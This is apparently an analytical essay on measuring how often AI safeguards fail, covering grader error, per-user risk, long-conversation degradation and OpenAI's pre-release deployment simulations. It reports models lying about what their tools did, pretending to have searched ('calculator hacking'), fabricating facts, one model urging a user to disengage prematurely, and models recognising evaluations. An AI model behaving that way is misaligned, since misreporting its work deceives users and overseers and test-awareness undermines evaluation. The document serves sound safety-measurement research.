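A safeguard can also fail by omission, and counting those failures requires deciding what the model should have done. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imagined month, from a fictional user who drifts from odd experiences into psychotic beliefs. Four models never described the situation in clinical terms, and seven never advised the user to step back from the chatbot. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the crisis but kept offering its own support, so whether it failed depends on which of those two responses the definition requires. Claude Haiku 4.5 was advising the user to disengage by day 3,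 which the team considers premature. If only missing responses count as failures, this overreaction would be recorded as a success.

Definitions also change over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports measured rates of 32 to 70 harassment violations per 100,000 turns of real ChatGPT use for four earlier GPT-5 models. The forecast of 8.6 is much lower, but OpenAI has since changed its forecasting method and merged the hate and harassment categories in its benchmark, so readers can't tell how much of the drop comes from better behaviour.

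### The baseline without a safeguard

The 85% pregnancy rate without contraception corresponds to how often the same failures would happen with a safeguard switched off. Developers can measure this more directly than contraceptive researchers can, because they can run the same conversations with and without the safeguard.

Suppose a model without refusal training would break a policy in 200 of every 100,000 turns. Refusal training lowers this to 10, and an output filter blocks 8 of those, so 2 reach users. The baseline for refusal training is 200 turns, and it fails in 5% of them. The baseline for the filter is 10 turns, and it fails in 20% of them. The whole system lets through 1% of the original violations. If the developer published only the final rate of 2 per 100,000, readers could not tell whether the safeguards were strong or users had rarely asked for anything forbidden.

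A replayed baseline keeps the users' side of the conversation fixed, but users would behave differently if the model never refused. Fewer would rephrase their requests and try again, and more would ask for things they now expect it to refuse, so the baseline could be too high or too low. A baseline for harm is harder to estimate because it has to cover what people would do without the AI system. They might find the same instructions with a search engine, or go through the same crisis alone.

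### Grader error at low rates

People cannot read millions of conversations, so developers mostly use another model to grade them. Two numbers describe the grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable replies it flags.

Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, and the grader catches 80% of failures but also flags 5 of every 100,000 acceptable replies. In 100,000 turns, it will flag about 8 real failures and 5 acceptable replies, for a measured rate of 13. That rate is 30% too high, even though the grader labels more than 99.99% of replies correctly. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

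Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that whether the measured rate is too high or too low depends on the true rate. For the grader in this example, missed failures and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of 25 per 100,000. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 25 and too low when it is above. Grading errors also make improvements look smaller than they are. If a new model halves the true rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000, the measured rate falls only from 13 to 9.

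Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Written for failures, it is

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

In the example, the false-alarm rate is too small to affect the divisor, so this gives (13 − 5) ÷ 0.8, or 10 per 100,000. The formula works only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate precisely. The rows below keep the measured rate at 13 and vary only the assumed false-alarm rate.

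| Assumed false alarms per 100,000 acceptable replies | Corrected failure rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 6.3 |
| 12 | 1.3 |
| 15 | −2.5 (impossible) |

To find the false-alarm rate, people have to check the grader on replies they know are acceptable. If they check 10,000, they should expect half a false alarm on average and will most likely see none. But seeing none is compatible with any rate up to about 30 per 100,000, a range that covers every row of the table. With a million checked replies, the range would narrow to roughly 3.6 to 6.4 false alarms per 100,000, and the corrected failure rate would lie between about 8 and 12. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled replies narrow the interval to ten percentage points. That may be good enough for an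 accuracy score, but it is a thousand times the failure rate considered here.

It takes much less work for people to recheck only the replies that the grader flags. The grader flags only 13 in every 100,000 turns, and a careful reviewer would confirm 8 of them and discard the rest. This removes the false alarms without having to estimate their rate, but it doesn't find the failures that the grader missed.

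Comparisons between models can be wrong even after correcting for grader errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of grader error rates for two models when the grader behaves differently on each. Suppose two models each fail 10 times per 100,000 turns, and the grader catches 8 of those failures. It also raises 5 false alarms on the older model and 7 on the newer one, which writes in a different style, so the measured rates are 13 and 15. A correction that assumes an 80% catch rate and 5 false alarms for both models gives 10 for the older one and 12.5 for the newer one, a false increase of 25%.

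Counting failures requires agreement on which replies are failures, and people don't always agree. Clinicians who judged replies to users in distress for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A developer can settle such disagreements with a written rule, but a different reasonable rule would give a different failure rate.

### Failures that nobody finds

Graders miss some failures, just as the US contraceptive survey misses some abortions. Researchers can correct the survey using a national abortion total, but AI developers have no equivalent total for failures. Reports from people harmed by chatbots, made through support groups and journalists, are evidence that failures happen, but nobody knows what share of all cases they represent.

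Developers also tend to overestimate a grader's sensitivity because they measure it on real failures that somebody already found, which are probably easier to spot. In the earlier example, the grader missed 2 failures per 100,000 turns, so a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 unflagged replies to find each one.

A grader has zero sensitivity to a kind of failure that nobody has defined. Williams and colleagues describe a behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. A grader told to look for harassment or self-harm would never have counted it.

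### Which turns count as exposure

If exposure includes only use in which a failure could have happened, a conversation about spreadsheets should not count toward a self-harm safeguard's exposure. Dividing failures by all turns shows how often users in general receive a bad reply, while dividing by only the turns that involve someone at risk shows how well the safeguard works when a person needs it. Both rates are useful, but the second can be thousands of times higher.

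OpenAI's October 2025 article gives estimates of how often the relevant situations arise.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the technology newsletter Platformer used the percentages to calculate that, of 800 million weekly users, about 1.2 million have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

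These are counts of people at risk rather than of safeguard failures. OpenAI also said that undesired replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after the change. Combining figures from different sources does not give a reliable rate either. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. Dividing this by 50 relevant messages per 100,000 would suggest a failure in about 7% of relevant messages, but the same calculation for emotional reliance gives 32.1 failures for every 30 relevant messages, which is impossible. The figures come from different months and probably from different definitions. A developer has to count failures and relevant turns in the same sample, with the same rules.

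Even a count meant to cover all turns usually leaves some out. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, traffic from outside developers' products, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may well prefer temporary chats, in which case the remaining sample would make misuse look rarer than it is.

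A turn is also a poor unit for agents. One request to a coding agent can set off hundreds of actions, such as editing files or sending data over a network, and any of them could go wrong. An agent and a chatbot with the same failure rate per turn could have very different rates per action. Reporting failures per task, along with the typical number of actions per task, would be more informative.

### From turns to people

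A rate per turn suits comparisons between models, but it doesn't give a user's own risk over a year. Someone who receives 20 replies a day gets 7,300 a year. If each reply independently carried the forecast risk of 8.6 in 100,000, the share of such users who received at least one harassment violation would be

1 − (1 − 0.000086)^7,300 ≈ 47%.

With the 63.4 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, the answer would be 99%.

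These figures are probably far too high, because failures are not spread evenly across users. A person who often asks a chatbot to write insults may receive several violations a week, while one who uses it for tax questions may never receive any. Suppose that 1% of users receive 90% of the violations. At the forecast rate, each of those users would get about 56 a year, and only about 6% of the other users would get any. The share of all users who received at least one would then be about 7% instead of 47%, even though the rate per turn is the same.

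Differences in how much people use the system have a similar effect. If half of users received 2 replies a day and the other half 38, the average would still be 20, but the yearly figure would fall from 47% to 38%.

OpenAI's mental health estimates show signs of this clustering. If 0.01% of messages suggest psychosis or mania, and those messages were spread randomly among users who each send 20 messages a week, 0.2% of users would send at least one each week. OpenAI's estimate is 0.07%, about a third of that. The figure of 20 is an assumption, but a higher one would widen the gap.

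In extreme cases, a few people can account for thousands of failures. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, or roughly 37,000. A developer that counted only messages could mistake these for small incidents affecting thousands of people. The researchers chose these users because they had come to harm, so the logs don't show how common such users are.

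Clustering also makes a measured rate less certain than it looks. With 60 independent failures, the margin of error is about 25% either way. But if six people had ten failures each, the sample would contain little more information than six independent failures, and the margin would be closer to 80%. To account for this, *DelusionEval* calculates its margins of error by resampling whole participants and conversations rather than single messages.

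A developer can't convert a rate per turn into a rate per user without knowing how the failures cluster among users. To measure the rate per user, the developer has to follow a random sample of accounts over a stated period and record which ones had a failure. This is harder to do privately because it requires linking each person's conversations. Williams and colleagues protected users by removing account identifiers before analysing their data, but this meant they could not calculate a rate per user. A developer could instead count each account's failures before deleting the identifiers.

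### Weakening in long conversations

Converting turns to years also assumes that every turn in a conversation carries the same risk. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

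In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations" about self-harm and suicide. It tested the models on conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures, so ordinary conversations should go better. But OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement whether 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If it meant 95% of replies, and failures were independent, only about 8% of conversations with 50 replies would contain no failures.

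Risk can also build up across separate conversations. Someone may mention suicidal thoughts in one chat and ask an innocent-looking question about medication in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry relevant facts from one conversation to the next for a limited time. On OpenAI's hard test cases for suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 39% when the warning signs were in earlier conversations and by 50% when they were earlier in the same long conversation. These percentages can't be converted into failure rates without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. If harm can depend on several conversations together, the person is a better unit of exposure than the conversation.

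An independent study found that safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three small open-weight models talk to a persistent hostile user, played by a second copy of the same model. Depending on the model and the topic, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of 51st replies. The simulated user's messages generally became milder as the conversations went on, which suggests that the accumulated history, and not just the latest message, weakened the safeguards. The study used only two harmful requests and one automated grader, and hardly any real users behave like the simulated one, so it does not show how much safeguards weaken in ordinary use.

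*DelusionEval* is closer to real use because it uses real logs. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% with another 350 earlier messages included. Longer histories also led to more delusional replies and more replies that built a relationship, romantic or otherwise, but had no clear effect on flattery or on help with causing harm. The grader agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time, which is adequate for detecting a difference this large but would be useless for measuring a rate of 10 per 100,000.

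Longer conversations make some models less safe and others more cautious. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same delusional conversation, cut to 0, 50 or 116 turns, and had people rate the replies that followed. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly, apparently because the longer history gave them more evidence that something was wrong. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking is of little use now, but the finding means that the effect of length should be measured for each model, not assumed to increase risk.

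The user's behaviour matters as well as the number of turns. Cheng (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three models in mental health conversations. The models crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the simulated user followed a fixed script, and after 4.64 when the user adapted to their replies.

### A life table for conversations

A life table that uses turns in place of months can handle a risk that changes with length. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 for each of the first 100 turns and 1 in 10,000 for each turn after that. A conversation of 50 turns then has a risk of about 0.05%. For 200 turns it is

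1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100 × (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 1.1%.

The longer conversation has four times as many turns but about 22 times the risk. Someone who instead had four separate 50-turn conversations would face a total risk of only 0.2%.

An average over all traffic would hide this almost completely. If 99% of conversations had 50 turns and 1% had 200, the overall rate would be about 1.2 per 100,000 turns, barely above the rate for short conversations. Yet the 2% of turns that came after the hundredth in a conversation would produce about 17% of the failures.

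Published results from a medical test show how a life table differs from a simple rate at each turn. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves. Readers can calculate the last column below from its published counts.

| Turn | Unsafe replies | First unsafe reply, among conversations still safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 53.7% |
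| 3 | 53.1% | 16.6% |

More than half of the replies at the third turn were unsafe, but most of these came in conversations that already contained an unsafe reply. Among conversations that were still safe, only about one in six failed at that turn. A life table built from the rates in the last column gives a 71.6% chance of at least one unsafe reply, which matches the share that *TAF-MED* reports. Treating the rates in the middle column as independent would give 87%. The declining rates that Salmani and Lewis found also cover all replies at a given turn, including those after a first failure, so they can't be used directly in a life table.

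Researchers have already used methods of this kind on conversations. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) calculates, for each of eight rounds, the risk that a model that has held firm so far will give its first wrong answer under pressure. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a close relative of the life table, to follow conversations until the first reply with a low safety score. It censors conversations that stay safe for ten turns at that point. An average time to failure, like Cheng's, will make the safeguard look weaker than it is if it leaves out conversations that never fail.

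### Bans, departures and updates

Censoring is simple in a laboratory because researchers choose in advance the turn at which every conversation stops, but in real use people drop out of observation for reasons connected with their risk.

Account bans are a clear case, since developers try to ban the users most likely to cause a failure. Suppose 100 hostile accounts each have a 10% chance per week of getting forbidden help, and at the end of the first week the developer bans half of those that haven't yet succeeded. On average, 10 accounts succeed in the first week, 45 of the other 90 remain, and 4.5 of those succeed in the second week, for a total of 14.5%. A life table that censors banned accounts gives 19%, the share that would have succeeded without any bans.

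The 19% figure is correct for the model and its filters alone, and the 14.5% figure is correct for the whole system, including account monitoring. A typical-use rate for the whole system should use the lower figure, with banned accounts still in the denominator. The 19% also depends on the banned accounts being no more dangerous than the rest. If the developer banned the most skilled attackers first, the life table would understate what the filters alone would have let through. A banned person may also come back with a new account, and counting accounts would then treat one determined attacker as several people with short histories.

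Departures are harder to interpret, because a user may stop after too many refusals, after a competitor releases something better, or after coming to harm, and the developer's log may look the same in each case. Within a conversation, people who meet a refusal often have good reason to start again in a new window, which resets the turn count and makes the first conversation look like a success. Some safeguards also end the observation. In the test by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 closed the conversation on the last day instead of replying. That could be a success, a failure or a censored observation, depending on what the user needed at that moment, so the developer should choose a rule for such cases before looking at the results.

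AI products are updated while people are using them, a problem contraceptive researchers rarely face. The four models in Williams and colleagues' data covered about eight months of use, or roughly two months each, so nobody could have observed a one-year failure rate for any of them. For the typical category of failure, the rate varied more within a single model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI had adjusted the models' hidden instructions and other settings while they were in service, and the analysis can't separate the effects of these adjustments from those of changes in what users asked.

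A developer could censor every user at each update, which keeps the product constant but limits the study to a few weeks or months. Alternatively, it could treat the whole service as the product and follow users across updates with a week-by-week life table. This can produce a real one-year figure for what users experienced, but it doesn't measure how safe the newest model is, because most of the exposure will have been to earlier models. A conversation can also continue after an update, so the new model may be responding to a history that another model wrote. The developer should record which model wrote each reply, so that it can tell a failure of the new model from the delayed effect of an earlier model.

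## Can the ordinary failure rate be forecast before release?

OpenAI used each of the GPT-5 models discussed earlier for only about two months before replacing it. A developer that waits for a failure rate from real use will therefore get it after the release decision, when the model is close to retirement. Deployment simulation estimates the rate before release by having the new model reply to real past conversations and counting how often its replies fail. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made such forecasts for GPT-5 models and compared them with what happened after release.

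### Replaying past conversations

Suppose a ChatGPT user asked GPT-5.2 to write to a noisy neighbour and then asked for a nastier version of the letter. OpenAI could use that conversation to help forecast the behaviour of the next model, GPT-5.4, as follows:

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent traffic, which happens to include the request for a nastier letter. Software removes details that identify the user.
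2. The team keeps the conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
3. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. A grader checks every reply for each listed kind of failure, using fixed instructions. The share of replies that fail is the forecast, and the team freezes it.
6. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

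Because the sample is random, the failure rate among replayed replies can be used directly as the forecast. If 25 of 100,000 replayed replies break the hate policy, the forecast is 25 per 100,000 turns.

The method replays only one reply per conversation. GPT-5.4 continues a conversation in which GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies, and the user never responds to the new reply. Williams and colleagues also simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. However, some failures develop over long conversations in which the user and the model influence each other. Replaying one reply can show how a new model would handle such a conversation, but it can't show how often the new model's own replies would lead to one.

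The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content, such as hate or replies that encourage emotional dependence on the chatbot, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. Starting from GPT-5, the team forecast failure rates for the three later releases. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, and fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcome only for GPT-5.4.

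### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, a developer wants to know which failures are about to become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the challenging-prompts benchmark on nine content categories across three model changes, 27 cases in all. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases and the benchmark in 7. Over all 27 cases, many with changes small enough to be noise, the simulation was right 20 times and the benchmark 16 times.

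Extremism accounts for three of the benchmark's six errors on the larger changes. Every model scored perfectly on the extremism prompts, so the benchmark predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. Real extremism violations were also very rare. At the measured rates of 2.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.1 and 0.8 for GPT-5.2, a sample of 200,000 turns would contain about four and two violations respectively. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmark in 7. The two methods disagreed on only two of those cases, both about violent wrongdoing, and the simulation was right on both. This still favours the simulation, but it is much weaker evidence than 12 against 7. The benchmark's failure on extremism still matters, because a test on which every model gets full marks can't predict an increase.

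Sexual content violations rose from 53.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.1 to 88.7 with GPT-5.2, although the simulation and the benchmark had both predicted a fall.

### Predicting the rate itself

The team measures a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is therefore wrong by a factor of 2 whether the observed rate is 5 or 20. Most of the 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories and three releases, were within a factor of 2 to 5. OpenAI's public summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5 and worst errors that can be roughly ten times larger.

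The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
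| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But its forecast for emotional reliance was only a third of the real rate. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the real rate more than tripled and was 21 times higher than the forecast.

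The forecasts also tended to underestimate violations. Of the 11 content forecasts for GPT-5.4, eight were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Together, they added up to about 222 violations per 100,000 turns, compared with about 312 observed.

The paper does not specify whether the production rates are model-level or system-level. If they exclude replies that a filter blocked, the model's own failure rates were higher than the observed ones, and the forecasts were further below them than the comparison shows.

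Using the same grader on the simulation and on real use after release can make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the true failure rate is 2 per 100,000 turns in the simulation and 6 after release, so the forecast is off by a factor of 3. If the grader also raises 5 false alarms per 100,000 turns in both samples, the measured rates are 7 and 11, and the forecast appears to be off by a factor of only 1.6. Williams and colleagues tested how well the method predicts the grader's later verdicts, which is somewhat easier than predicting real failures.

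### Assuming that nothing will change

A forecast is worth making only if it is more accurate than a guess that takes less work. The easiest guess is that the new model will fail as often as the old one, and the simulation was no more accurate than that overall. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the median error across the 20 categories is about 1.5 both for the simulation and for a guess that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

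For the formal comparison, the team used a scoring rule that penalises a forecast for making the observed number of failures look unlikely. When failures are rare, the penalty comes close to

penalty = p − r × ln(p),

where p is the forecast and r the observed rate, both per 100,000 turns. The penalty is smallest when p equals r. It also gives much more weight to common failures, because being wrong by a factor of 2 about something that happens 300 times costs far more than the same error about something that happens three times.

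By this rule the simulation did better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories but worse in total. It gained about 97 points on lying about tools but lost 100 on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking, while gains and losses in the other 17 categories almost cancelled out. Because three categories largely decided the result, the study can't establish that either method is generally better.

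Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation did better where it mattered most, predicting more accurately than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But selecting those categories favours the simulation, because using the old rates amounts to forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly where the change was large. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. In the nine more stable categories, the simulation had the smaller error in only three.

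A developer could combine the two sources by taking the level from the old model's real traffic and the change from the simulation:

forecast = old model's observed rate × (new model's simulated rate ÷ old model's simulated rate).

Using the ratio of the two simulated rates cancels out any fault that affects both simulations equally. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's observed rate of 56.0 by 36.5 ÷ 37.6 gives 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 is. Across the nine content categories for which the paper gives all the necessary figures, this formula has a median error of about 1.25, compared with 1.35 for GPT-5.2's observed rates and 1.5 for the simulation alone. These errors were calculated after the fact for a single release, so the formula would need testing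 on later ones.

### Forecasts revised after release

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the team filed them publicly before seeing the results. According to an appendix to the paper, the team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the second forecasts were blind but were not made before release.

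After looking at the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One was in the calculation that turned benchmark scores into predicted rates, and fixing it made the benchmark a stronger competitor to the team's own method. The other was a copying error that listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Both corrections weakened the case for the team's method, so it is hard to suspect the team of looking for a better result.

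The statistical test used here measures how often the simulation would do this well if it were no better than the alternative. For each category, the team subtracts one method's penalty from the other's. It then reverses the signs of these differences in every possible combination, of which there are 512 for nine categories, and counts how many give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one. The share that do is called the p-value, and a small p-value is evidence that the simulation is better than the alternative.

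| Version of the forecasts | p-value against the old model's rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but blind | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that existed when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 did not clearly beat either alternative. The final version narrowly beats the benchmark, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The evidence for the method is promising but depends on one blind trial that the team had to correct.

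### Test scores and production rates

The same study lets readers compare a model's scores on hard prompts with its failure rates in ordinary use. The results for GPT-5.4 were as follows.

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 production turns | First rate ÷ second rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
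| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

The benchmark scores are model-level. Hard prompts about violence produced failures more than twice as often as hard prompts about sexual content, yet in production sexual content violations were eight times as common as violence violations. The ratio in the last column varies by a factor of 20 between categories, so no single multiplier could convert one column into the other.

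The zeros are more worrying than the high scores. GPT-5.4's benchmark failure rate for non-violent crime was zero, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In ordinary use, it still helped with such crime 11.4 times in every 100,000 turns, only slightly less than GPT-5.2's 13.2, so users would have noticed hardly any improvement. Once a model passes every prompt in a test set, the remaining failures happen on requests that the set doesn't contain.

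A separate conversion for each category might still work. Williams and colleagues tried this by fitting a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models:

ln(production rate) = α × ln(benchmark failure rate) + β.

They then put GPT-5.4's benchmark results into these equations. The line for non-violent wrongdoing predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 turns, a sixteenth of the real rate, while the simulation predicted 12.0 and was almost exactly right. For harassment, the line predicted 47.6 and the simulation 36.5, so the benchmark came closer to the observed 63.4. The simulation had the lower penalty in six of the nine categories. Each line has two unknowns and only three data points, so a single odd result can tilt it badly. More releases would improve the fit if the developer kept the benchmark unchanged, but OpenAI has already merged or renamed some of its categories.

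### Faults in the replay and changes in traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people use the new model for different things. Once the new model is in use, the developer can separate these errors with one more simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations. The traffic is then the right traffic, so any difference from the observed rate must come from the replay itself or from chance. The two errors multiply:

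observed ÷ forecast = (observed ÷ self-replay) × (self-replay ÷ forecast).

The first factor on the right measures the fidelity of the replay, and the second measures the change in traffic. Suppose the forecast was 10 per 100,000 turns, the self-replay gives 20 and the observed rate is 15. The change in traffic doubled the rate, but the replay overstates the rate by a third, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5. Because the two errors can partly cancel, a forecast can be accurate by luck.

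For GPT-5.4, faults in the replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the biggest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the simulation through different software from the live product, which OpenAI has since changed. The company considers this good news because software is easier to fix than user behavior is to predict.

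The traffic error may not stay small, however. All the models in the study belonged to one series and offered users much the same features. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will bring it requests that don't appear in the old conversations. The second factor also includes changes the model itself causes. A model that flatters people more in its early replies will receive different messages later, and a replay of its predecessor's conversations won't contain them.

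More recent conversations should give better forecasts. The team based GPT-5.4's forecast on conversations from a window that ended on January 31, and measured the actual failure rate from March 12 to 26. Failure rates often changed more while one model was in service than between models, so the six-week gap could matter. The measurement also covered only two weeks in March, and that rate might not hold for the following two months.

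### Traffic that the forecasts leave out

The replayed sample covers only consumer ChatGPT traffic to Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer. It leaves out coding sessions and use by OpenAI's own employees, in addition to the traffic already mentioned, such as business accounts and other companies' products.

Because of these exclusions, the forecast covers only part of typical use. Consumer ChatGPT runs with the settings OpenAI chose. Outside developers can write their own instructions for the model, and many of the mistakes that separate typical use from perfect use would occur in their products. A forecast from ChatGPT conversations includes users' ordinary behaviour, some of it hostile, but hardly any of these developers' errors. It is a typical-use rate for one product, measured among people who let OpenAI use their data.

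### Whether models recognise the replay

A replayed conversation has an advantage over an invented test because a real person wrote it for a real purpose. To check whether models can distinguish real use from tests, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a mixture of real conversations, replayed conversations and runs from conventional tests, and asked it to label each one as real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

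A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested. In real traffic, GPT-5.2 mentioned that its alignment might be under evaluation in 0.018% of conversations. In two groups of tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating, the rates were 1.2% and 26.8%. The rates for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic on every measure.

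In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The low recognition rate is good evidence that replays look like ordinary use, but weaker evidence that a more capable successor would not recognise them.

### Chat forecasts in system cards

OpenAI included experimental forecasts in the system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, and described the method more fully in the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026. The GPT-5.6 forecast covers only GPT-5.6 Sol and uses past conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI labels the results, including the rate of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, as model-level.

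The card compares a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that faults common to both cancel out in the predicted change. OpenAI predicts about as many violations overall as before. It judged two changes unlikely to be noise: the rise in sexual content mentioned earlier and a fall of about 40% in bad replies on mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns. OpenAI used a lenient threshold, accepting a 10% risk of a false positive in each category and making no allowance for testing several at once. If there were no real changes in any of the ten categories, up to one would still cross the threshold by chance on average, so one of the two changes could easily be a false positive.

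The absolute rates don't benefit from this cancellation. To check them, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and compared the results with the model's real failure rates. The median error was 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where chance has more effect. This suggests that the replay had improved since GPT-5.4. But the test measures only how faithful the replay is, not the error from changes in traffic, so the full error of the Sol forecast is probably larger.

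Only a comparison with later traffic can show the full error, and the card doesn't include one for the previous release. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed its simulation too much to compare them fairly with GPT-5.5's production rates. The company said it would give priority to making this comparison possible in future cards. A forecast loses most of its advantage over a benchmark score if nobody can check it afterwards. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old grader and measurement procedure running until it has checked the forecast, even after building a better version.

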